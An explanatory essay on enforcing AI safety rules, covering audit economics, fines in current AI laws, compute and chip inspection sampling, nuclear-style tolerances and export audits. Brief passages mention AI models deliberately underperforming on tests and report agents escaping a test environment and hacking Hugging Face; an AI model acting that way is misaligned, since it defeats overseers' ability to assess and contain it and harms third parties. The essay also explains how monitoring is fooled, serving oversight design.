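A monitor with a small budget can concentrate on companies it has caught before. In Winston Harrington's 1988 model of environmental enforcement, the regulator divides firms into two groups by compliance record and inspects the group with the worse record more often. A firm moves to the worse group when an inspection finds a violation, and moves back when a later inspection finds it in compliance.

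Suppose the gain is still 2 and the fine 10, and the monitor audits 5% of companies with a clean record each month and 11% of those on a watch list. A company that always violates ends up permanently on the list, where it nets 2 − 1.1 = 0.90 a month. A company that complies while on the list gets off after about nine months on average. It can then net 1.50 a month by violating for about 20 months before the monitor catches it again. It averages 1.03 a month over the whole cycle, so complying while on the list is better. About 31% of companies therefore comply at any one time, and the monitor audits just under 7% of companies a month. If it spread the same audits evenly, the expected fine would be about 0.70 a month and every company would violate.

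The drawback is that companies with clean records keep violating, because the prospect of joining them motivates the others to comply. Harrington's scheme gets more compliance from a budget too small to deter every company, but it is a poor substitute for the 20% audit rate, which would. It might work better if being on the list were itself a burden, for instance because each audit delayed a product launch.

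Leniency for companies that confess can reduce the number of audits without weakening deterrence, as Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994. Suppose a monitor audits 20% of 100 companies and fines violators 10, so the expected fine for violating is 2. Thirty companies would gain more than 2 by violating, so they do. The monitor then offers a guaranteed fine of slightly under 2 to any company that reports itself. All 30 accept, since staying silent would cost them 2 on average, and the other 70 still comply. The monitor now has to audit only 20% of those 70, which takes 14 audits instead of 20.

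All 14 inspections find nothing, so the commitment problem returns. If the monitor skips them, staying silent carries no risk and companies stop confessing. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, a company can fall out of compliance despite its best efforts, and it may keep quiet in the hope of fixing the problem before the next inspection. A lower penalty for early disclosure removes the temptation to wait. After reporting a problem, the company pays a steady fine and faces no inspections until it reports that it is compliant again. An AI developer that discovers one of its safeguards has been off for a week would face much the same choice between reporting the problem and keeping quiet while fixing it.

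Audits can also depend on what a company reports about itself. Economists call this costly state verification, where the "state" is a private fact that the principal must pay to confirm. For example, a lender has little reason to examine the books of a borrower who repays in full, but does examine them when a borrower claims to be unable to pay.

Suppose a developer classifies its own models as low, medium or high risk, and higher classes require more safeguards. For a high-risk model, claiming "medium" saves the developer 1 and claiming "low" saves it 2. With a fine of 10, auditing just over 10% of "medium" claims and just over 20% of "low" claims makes lying unprofitable. Claims of "high" need no audit, because the developer gains nothing by overstating a model's risk. If the models are split equally among the three classes, the monitor audits about 10% of them overall, half as many as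 it would need to if it ignored the reports.

Das and colleagues calculate such audit rates for cases like benefit claims, where applicants may understate their assets. They assume that an audit reliably exposes a false report, which is optimistic for AI models that can deliberately underperform on a test. Which reports are best to audit also depends on the tools available. In Ahmadzadeh (2026), *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, the principal can't use payments. Even with full commitment, the principal excludes the least efficient agents and leaves the most efficient uninspected. It inspects some of those in between and rewards them if their reports prove true.

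### Violators who change their methods

All these schemes assume that the monitor can recognize a violation. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a sanctioned firm can redesign its conduct, and the regulator has to learn to detect the new version. For example, an AI company told to stop publishing only its best test runs might start choosing easier tests.

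Their model has three equilibria. The firm may comply fully, do harm until the regulator recognises the violation and then stop, or keep redesigning the violation indefinitely. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the speed of detection determines which one occurs. Suppose a violation earns the firm 2 a month until the regulator recognises it, the sanction is 10 and a redesign costs 4. A first violation is profitable if recognition takes more than five months, and a redesigned one is profitable if it takes more than seven.

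| Months to recognise each version | What the firm does | Months of harm in ten years | Cases for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Keeps redesigning | 120 | 6 |
| 10 | Keeps redesigning | 120 | 12 |
| 6 | Stops when caught | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | Complies | 0 | 0 |

Cutting detection time from 20 months to 10 doubles the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm. Cutting it to six months prevents 95% of the harm. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern when regulators invest in AI monitoring: below a threshold, extra monitoring can create congestion instead of deterring violations. This qualifies the case for letting enforcement improve gradually as it gets cheaper, since a regulator that stops halfway may spend the money and prevent little harm. The threshold also rises if the firm uses AI to make redesigns cheaper. In the example, if a redesign costs half as much, the regulator has to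 recognise violations within six months instead of seven to stop the cycle.

Congestion is worse when people have to review what the software flags. Suppose 50 of 10,000 company records contain a violation and reviewers can check 100 flagged records a month. A tool that flags 80% of the violations and 1% of the innocent records produces about 140 flags, and reviewers who check 100 of these at random find about 29 violations. A more sensitive tool that flags every violation but also 3% of the innocent records produces about 350 flags, so the same reviewers find only about 14.

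## What changes when the fine is too small or the harm could be catastrophic?

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, potential violators' gains are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and a violator could pay as much as $10,000. Suppose a law caps the fine at $1,000. Even if the enforcer detected every violation, the half of potential violators who would gain more than $1,000 would still profit.

The cap also makes detection less worthwhile, because each extra percentage point of detection probability now raises the threshold by $10 instead of $100. If the harm is still $1,500 and detection costs are unchanged, the best detection probability falls from 10.7% to 3.7%. The threshold is then $37, and 98% of people violate. Enforcing the rule is only about $14 per person better than not enforcing it. Detecting every violation would be worthwhile only if each one did at least $41,000 of harm, and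 even then half of all people would still violate.

### Companies that can't pay for the harm

A violator's wealth can limit the sanction just as a law can. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on running it safely.

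Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $1.5 million a year would cut its annual probability from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a company with $200 million in assets can't lose more than its assets, so the safeguard saves the company only $1 million a year on average, and the company doesn't buy it.

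That calculation assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that installs the safeguard owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Installing it therefore removes the whole $2 million expected liability, so the company buys it. Shavell finds that negligence rules generally reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. With $100 million in assets, the company would save only $1 million and would again not buy the safeguard.

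Compulsory insurance can help because a company that has to pay a premium for the full risk won't take up an activity whose dangers outweigh its benefits. It also encourages safety if the insurer can see how careful the company is and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, the company may be less careful than before, since it no longer has its own assets at stake. A legislature could instead require a minimum level of assets, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that this may keep out companies whose activities are worthwhile. For example, a small chemical company might be able to afford the $100,000 of harm it causes on average, but not a $2 million accident.

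These difficulties strengthen the case for checks before any harm occurs. A regulator can refuse to let the plant open without the safeguard, and this works even if the company couldn't pay for an accident. But the regulator has to know which safeguards to require, which is harder for a new technology. Shavell adds that safety rules alone lead to too much of the risky activity, because a company that follows them doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs.

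A large AI developer could probably pay for $1 billion of damage, but no company could pay for a severe pandemic. Some proposals would reduce developers' liability further. *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it published its safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

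### The fines in current AI laws

The European Union has by far the largest maximum fine for frontier developers. For providers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many different tasks), the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists it as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the percentage applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group. The 3% limit therefore applies once group turnover passes €500 million.

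The American state laws cap fines at fixed amounts. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts New York's limits at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same limits for Illinois's SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

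The table shows the deterrence threshold that each maximum fine would produce. The EU row assumes a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Deterred at 5% detection | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €600 million | €30 million | €60 million | €300 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
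| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Illinois SB 315, later violations | $3 million | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |

The same developer might gain roughly €17 million to €83 million by skipping a safety step and releasing a model a month early. This assumes that the early release adds between 2% and 10% to one month's revenue, which is about €1.7 billion, and that half of the addition is profit. Both percentages and the profit margin are guesses, but the state fines would deter the developer only if those guesses were far too high. If a euro is treated as equal to a dollar, even a $3 million fine with certain detection is less than a fifth of the lowest estimated gain. The EU's maximum fine would deter a gain of €83 million if the chance of detection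 were above about 14%.

The EU fine could be much lower than the maximum. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine has to be proportionate to how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel the fine.

The state fines look more adequate for paperwork violations. If a report costs $80,000 to prepare, a 10% chance of a $1 million fine makes skipping it unprofitable. Some reporting breaches are also easy to detect, because anyone can check whether a document is on a website. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes an accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. It is much harder to discover that a published document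 is false, or that a company ignored its own safety framework.

The maximum fines in California and New York were originally ten times higher. California's legislators lowered theirs from $10 million while trying to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's started at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York's governor had pushed for lower penalties, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest".

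The fines are small compared with the harm. All three state laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A violation that raised the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand would do $1 million of expected harm. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $10 million for the expected fine to match that harm. If the violation raised the chance by one in a hundred, the fine would have to be $100 million.

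### Sanctions other than fines

A regulator could also take a model off the market. Losing a month of sales would cost the hypothetical developer about €830 million in profit, using the same guess about its margin. A 10% chance of that would cost it €83 million on average, as much as the top estimate of its gain from releasing early.

But a suspension also hurts people who did nothing wrong. A fine moves money from the company to the treasury, while a suspension leaves a hospital or software firm without a tool it depends on. Regulators therefore have a good reason to hesitate, and companies can anticipate that hesitation. If the developer expects only one in ten caught violations to lead to a suspension, the average cost falls from €83 million to about €8 million.

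Governments may also hesitate for financial reasons. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

California sued OpenAI after the company's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state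 wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

Taking away the profits from a violation avoids the problem of a fixed cap on fines, but it isn't enough to deter a company that might escape detection. If a violation earns €40 million and the company has a 50% chance of having to hand it back, it keeps €20 million on average. The court would have to add a penalty of at least €40 million to make the violation unprofitable.

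Some members of Congress want the government to be able to intervene more directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Penalties would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even that might be too little to deter the largest companies. The hypothetical developer earns about €27 million in profit a day, so if one model brought in more than three-quarters of that profit, defying the order could be cheaper than obeying it. The bill might also not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because it excludes incidents during structured testing.

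Anthropic's draft bill would give the government a narrower power, to halt a model only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could order one, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. These limits would protect companies and their customers from arbitrary shutdowns, but they would also make suspension useless against ordinary misconduct. A company that had falsified a test result could keep selling the model until somebody showed that a catastrophe was imminent.

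Personal liability would address a different weakness of fines, which is that shareholders pay them. An executive who earns a bonus for launching on time may not care much about a fine the company pays. SB 53's penalties apply to the developer rather than its managers. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can influence people whose assets are too small for fines to deter them, but that criminal sanctions are costly for society to impose. Dozens of people at an AI company may contribute to the decision to release a model, so it could be hard to identify who was responsible. Executives who feared prosecution might also avoid asking questions whose answers could incriminate them.

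### The dispute over zero tolerance

Some people think the tolerated rate of misconduct should be close to zero when the harm would be irreversible. Fines deter misconduct by punishing violators after the fact, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no company left to fine and no chance to improve the rules. The basic model supports a near-zero rate when the harm is large enough, but only if the expected fine can match the largest possible gain from misconduct. If a cap on fines makes that impossible, the enforcer has to prevent violations directly, for instance by inspecting safeguards before a release.

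Proposals in Congress differ widely on how much risk to accept. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support from both parties for ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The FRONTIER Act instead refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

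Opponents of zero tolerance point out that the last few violations are the most expensive to find. Suppose a severe violation would do $1 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. Each layer of auditing costs $1 million and catches half of what the previous layers missed, in time to prevent the harm. The first layer prevents $5 million of expected harm, the second $2.5 million and the third $1.25 million. A fourth would prevent only $625,000, less than it costs, so the enforcer should stop at three, which leaves a 12.5% chance of missing a violation if one occurs.

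If the harm were $100 billion, the same reasoning would justify nine layers, and the chance of missing the violation would fall to 0.2%. So cost-benefit analysis can still justify something close to zero tolerance when the harm is extreme. In practice, nine layers would probably miss the violation more often than this, because a deception that fools one auditor may well fool the next.

False alarms are another cost. Suppose one of 1,000 planned releases hides a violation that would do $1 billion of harm, and a check catches it but also wrongly halts 5% of the others, or about 50 releases. If each mistaken halt costs the developer and its customers $20 million, the total is $1 billion, as much as the harm prevented. If the violation would do $100 billion of harm, the check is clearly worthwhile. Mistaken fines also weaken deterrence. If innocent companies face a 2% chance of a $1 million fine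 and violators a 10% chance, violating adds only $80,000 to the expected fine, instead of the $100,000 it would add without mistaken fines.

Society also loses benefits when it delays or blocks a useful model. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI safeguards to seat belts and traffic laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, and the comparison works less well for risks such as an engineered pandemic, because a country can learn from thousands of separate car crashes but might not get the chance to learn from its first engineered pandemic.

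This suggests that tolerance should depend on the type of violation. The next table uses invented figures to compare 200 late or incomplete reports a year with a single severe breach, such as releasing a model without a required safeguard against helping people make biological weapons. The breach has a 5% chance of happening in any year and, if it happens, a 20% chance of causing $1 billion of harm.

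| | Reporting breaches | Severe breach |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number per year | 200 | 0.05 |
| Average harm from each | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Expected harm per year | $4 million | $10 million |
| Saved by halving the number | $2 million | $5 million |

If $1 million could halve either type of breach, the enforcer should spend it on the severe type first. Its annual statistics would then look bad, because it would still record 200 reporting breaches and in most years would have no severe breach to cite as evidence of its work. An agency that wanted to look effective would be tempted to spend the money on late reports instead, which would prevent 100 violations a year.

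The ranking depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If the catastrophe would do less than $400 million of harm, the reporting breaches become the bigger problem. If the severe breach is ten times as likely as assumed, its expected harm is $100 million a year. Supporters of zero tolerance can fairly argue that underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it, since an enforcer that spends too much on auditing can cut back later, while one that misses a catastrophe can't undo it. This is a strong argument for checking dangerous models very thoroughly before release, but it does little to justify the same effort on every late form.

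But some reporting breaches belong in the severe category. A missing risk assessment might be a clerical delay, or it might mean that nobody assessed the risk. An enforcer could tolerate a report that arrives a week late but follow up quickly whenever a company fails to report a dangerous incident.

The state laws leave limited room to adjust the fine for these differences. New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, whether a company fails to file a required document or fails to follow its own safety framework. The attorney general can ask for a smaller fine when the breach is minor, but can't exceed the cap however severe the breach is.

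## How much checking do inspections of computing power need?

If a fine is too small to deter a company, the enforcer has to find the violation early enough to stop it. This may be easier for rules on large-scale AI training than for most safety rules, because an inspector can count the chips. The inspector has to establish where the chips are, for instance whether servers exported to a Malaysian firm are still in Malaysia, and whether anyone is using them for an undeclared or forbidden training run.

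Checking where a chip is located is easier than checking how it was used. An inspector who arrives a month late can still find a chip in the wrong country, but can't tell a chip that was used for a forbidden training run from any other chip.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large country, so they would have to check a random sample. Suppose the country has *N* chips, someone is misusing *k* of them, and the inspector checks *n* chips drawn at random. A check on a misused chip exposes the misuse with probability *d*. Each check then has a *dk*/*N* chance of finding something, and the chance that at least one of the *n* checks does so is

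1 − (1 − *dk*/*N*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are misused and checks always detect misuse, 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one misused chip, and 459 give a 99% chance. If each check detects misuse only 80% of the time, 287 checks are needed for a 90% chance.

| Share of chips misused | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 99% detection | Checks for 90% if each works 80% of the time |
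|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 28 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 287 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 | 2,878 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are misused. If that share is 1%, 230 checks are enough whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. But a dangerous training run needs a certain number of chips, so its share falls as the country's stock grows. A run that needs 10,000 chips uses 1% of a stock of 1 million, and the inspector needs 230 checks. If the stock grows to 10 million, the same run uses 0.1% of it and the inspector needs 2,302.

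Raising the chance of catching such a project from 90% to 99% doubles the number of checks. At $3,000 each, the additional 229 checks cost $687,000. If there is a 1% chance that someone is running such a project, the additional checks are worth the money when catching it would prevent more than about $760 million of harm. This leaves out any deterrent effect, which would strengthen the case for them.

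More checks also produce more false alarms. If one check in a thousand wrongly flags a chip, 230 checks have a 21% chance of raising at least one false alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the error rate would have to be at most about one in 4,500.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the odds of the next. Inspectors wouldn't normally check the same chip twice, so this isn't quite true, but the effect is small and means they need fewer checks. If 10 of 1,000 chips are misused, they would need 205 checks instead of 230.

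Clustering is a bigger problem, because operators keep chips in data centres and a training run uses many neighbouring chips at once. Suppose 100 data centres hold 10,000 chips each, and one of them devotes all its chips to a forbidden run. An inspector who saves on travel by checking 46 chips at each of five sites makes 230 checks but has only a 5% chance of visiting the right site. An inspector who picks 230 chips at random from the whole country would visit about 90 of the 100 sites. The number of sites visited is therefore often a better measure of an inspection programme than the number of chips checked.

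The same deception can defeat every check. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. They then allegedly reused some for a US Department of Commerce inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers.

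TechRadar reports that the auditor in August was allegedly off-site, at entertainment the Southeast Asian company had paid for, and received photos and videos of the dummies. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty on 9 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Supermicro's co-founder pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant is a fugitive.

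An inspector who read the serial numbers of 230 such replicas could have found them all correct. If a deception has a 20% chance of fooling every check at once, the chance of detection can't exceed 80% however many chips the inspector looks at, and with 230 checks it is 72%. Changing the check helps more here than repeating it. A non-working replica can't run a program, so the inspector could pick servers at random, switch them on and give them something to compute.

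### Finding out what a chip has done

The idea of sampling chips to learn about their past use comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. The proposal has four parts.

The first is logging. At random moments, each chip records a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if the weights changed, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

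Inspectors then draw a random sample of chips and read their logs. A log helps only if the chip happened to record a fingerprint while working on the forbidden run, so *d* in the sampling formula becomes 1 − e^(−*fT*), where *f* is how often the chip records on average and *T* is how long it spent on the run. If chips record once a week and the run lasts 30 days, *d* is 99% and the inspector needs 233 checks to have a 90% chance of catching 1% misuse. If the run lasts 10 days, *d* falls to 76% and the inspector needs 302 checks.

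In the third part, the owner has to explain each fingerprint. It hands over a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model, and the inspectors confirm that this training would produce weights with that fingerprint. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so they repeat randomly chosen portions. By the same sampling formula, if the owner falsified 5% of the portions, repeating 45 of them would give a 90% chance of finding a false one.

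The last part is a directory of who owns each chip, kept up to date from the factory onwards. Without it, inspectors wouldn't know which chips they could sample from, and a company could train a model on unlisted chips.

Checking the transcripts is the weakest step. Shavit leaves open how to prove that a transcript is genuine, since an owner might construct an innocent-looking one that ends in the same weights. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can also give slightly different numbers, so inspectors have to allow some mismatch, which a forger could exploit. Shavit also considers collusion between owners, such as two companies passing a batch of clean chips back and forth so that inspectors examine the same ones twice.

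### What later proposals add, and what nobody has built

Chips already in data centres don't keep the logs that Shavit's scheme needs, so some later proposals put the measuring equipment outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that would copy a random sample of the data travelling between chips or servers. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data in characteristic ways, so an analyst could compare the sample with what the operator says it is running.

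They also propose sensors that measure power use. Suppose an operator declares a job that should draw 6 megawatts, and the sensor reads 9. The extra 3 megawatts might come from inefficiency or a second, undeclared job. The analyst could look for more evidence, such as the declared job running slower than it should.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers classifying a chip's work from coarse measurements, which would require little access, but warns that an operator might disguise the work and fool the classifier while losing only a little performance. Such a disguise lowers *d* in the sampling formula for all the misused chips at once, so additional checks might not compensate for it.

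Location checks are closer to being ready for use. A trusted server can send a chip a request and time the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two thousandths of a second can't have come from more than 300 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using such delays as a first screen, followed by a video or in-person inspection when something looks wrong. The screen provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an operator could stage them or feed the inspector synthetic footage.

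*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go much further than sampling. A technical body could restrict how chips operate, for instance by limiting the numerical precision of their calculations. The draft points out that American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Applying that rule to data centres would avoid most of the sampling problem, but it would require many inspectors. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least four full-time people, so 100 data centres would need at least 400. The inspectors would also need instruments that show what the chips are computing, because they couldn't see that by walking between the racks.

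Much of what inspectors need to check the location of chips already exists. To check how chips are used, they still lack a transcript that the owner can't forge, a workload classifier that the owner can't easily fool, and monitoring equipment that rival governments both trust. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps establish the location and ownership of many existing chips after the fact. That would fill in much of the directory, but it wouldn't show what the chips did before monitoring began.

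### A published tolerance: nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have worked with explicit tolerances for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance, but it states how much missing material it is looking for and how quickly it aims to notice.

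The amount is the "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. The timeliness goals are based on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The table uses the goals from the agency's 2001 glossary that apply to states where the agency has not concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear activities.

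| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Even when the inspectors meet the goal in the first row, a state could have finished the metal parts before they noticed.

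In 2001, the IAEA planned its sampling for a detection probability of either 90%, which it called "high", or 20%, which it called "low". It usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. If 1% of chips were misused, a 20% chance of detection would take 23 checks, while a 90% chance would take 230. If the misuse continued through five inspections, each with an independent 20% chance of catching it, the chance of catching it at least once would be 67%.

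Chip inspectors could learn a good deal from nuclear inspections. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material includes replacing missing items with dummies and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. To counter borrowing, the agency can inspect several facilities at the same time. At fuel plants, operators submit their data to an electronic mailbox almost as events happen, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. An operator therefore has to submit its data before it knows whether anyone will check them. Data centre operators could declare their workloads in the same way.

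The comparison is much weaker for the significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous run halved every year, a run that uses 1% of a country's chips today would use 0.125% in three years, and inspectors would need 1,841 checks instead of 230 to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Developers can also split a run among many small sites, so inspectors can't safely ignore data centres below a certain size.

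Late detection is also a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors who learn after two months that plutonium was diverted may still be able to recover it. A finished model is a file, and the developer could have copied it to many places in that time.

The IAEA originally concentrated on declared facilities, then broadened its approach in the 1990s after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states. The formula likewise covers only the chips on the inspector's list. If all the misused chips are missing from that list, the chance of detection is zero whatever the value of *n*.

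A government could still state its tolerance, as the IAEA does. It might announce that it aims for a 90% chance of detecting any undeclared run above a given size within a month, and revise the size every year. The public could then see how much the inspectors expect to miss, and legislators who thought it too much could pay for more inspections. But an operator could keep its runs just below the announced size, which is a reason to keep some chance of detecting smaller runs.

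### Export inspections: too few officers

Government inspections today mainly concern exports. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. It has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 checks a year on millions of controlled items of all kinds, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

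Smugglers appear to have taken advantage. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) summarises an estimate, co-written by Grunewald, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips may have reached China illegally in 2024. An agency that regularly checked a random sample of exported chips would know much more precisely than this how many had gone missing.

Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) reports another case, in which a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre in November 2026. The discovery owed less to an inspection than to a bank loan, for which a Chinese firm had pledged the rack as collateral. The rack's serial numbers appeared in regulatory filings, and the manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced them to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack in late 2025 and had signed a contract forbidding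 resale.

Grunewald proposes adding private inspectors by requiring importers of certain goods to hire an export auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would visit a data centre, check the number of servers against sales records, examine a few servers at random and report signs of diversion. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that didn't carry it out.

For each million AI chips, about 70 inspections a month would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. Grunewald puts the cost at $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of what the chips cost to buy. This would pay for 840 inspections a year at about $3,000 each. BIS would need between 6 and 14 staff to supervise the programme. If its own officers did the inspections instead, the number needed for one million chips would equal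 more than half of the 1,500 checks a year they now make for all goods.

The estimate depends on how the chips are spread out. If every site were the same size and auditors chose sites at random, 420 visits in six months would give a 95% chance of visiting any particular site at least once if there were about 140 sites, but only a 34% chance if there were 1,000. The estimate also depends on how often a visit exposes a missing chip. With 140 sites and an 80% success rate per visit, the chance of detection falls from 95% to about 91%, which is tolerable. But convincing dummy chips at every site would make detection unlikely.

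Six months could also be too slow. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. An auditor who discovered this in October could help convict the smugglers but would probably not get the servers back.

Even so, the proposal looks cheap for what it offers. If inspections cost ten times as much as estimated, they would still add only 0.05% to the price of the chips. Finding auditors who will report what they discover is harder. The importer would choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Grunewald lists manufacturers as possible auditors, but a manufacturer loses sales if it discovers that a large customer is a smuggler. BIS had not set up any accreditation system by July 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

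### Inspectors who spy

An inspector of computing power can abuse the job by spying for a rival state. The best-known precedent is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage. In March 1999, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge.

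By then the inspections had collapsed. UN weapons inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. Spying was only one of the disputes, but it gave Iraq a justification for keeping inspectors out that other governments had reason to believe.

Inspecting and spying can be hard to tell apart. UNSCOM itself listened to Iraqi communications to learn how officials were hiding weapons records. The units that moved those records also guarded Iraq's leaders, so the same recordings would have interested anyone planning an air strike. A device that copies data sent between AI chips could help show that an operator isn't training a forbidden model, but it might also capture pieces of a permitted model worth billions of dollars.

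The expected loss from theft can easily exceed the cost of the inspections. If each check has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking a model that cost $1 billion, the expected loss over 230 checks is about $23 million. The checks themselves cost $690,000, at $3,000 each. A company or government that expects such losses will resist inspections even if it has broken no rules.

Most of the proposed remedies limit what leaves the site. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors read fingerprints from the chips instead of weights. When they need to repeat part of a training run, they could do it at a neutral location, on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside network connection. The inspectors would learn whether the run complied with the rules, and no other information would leave the building.

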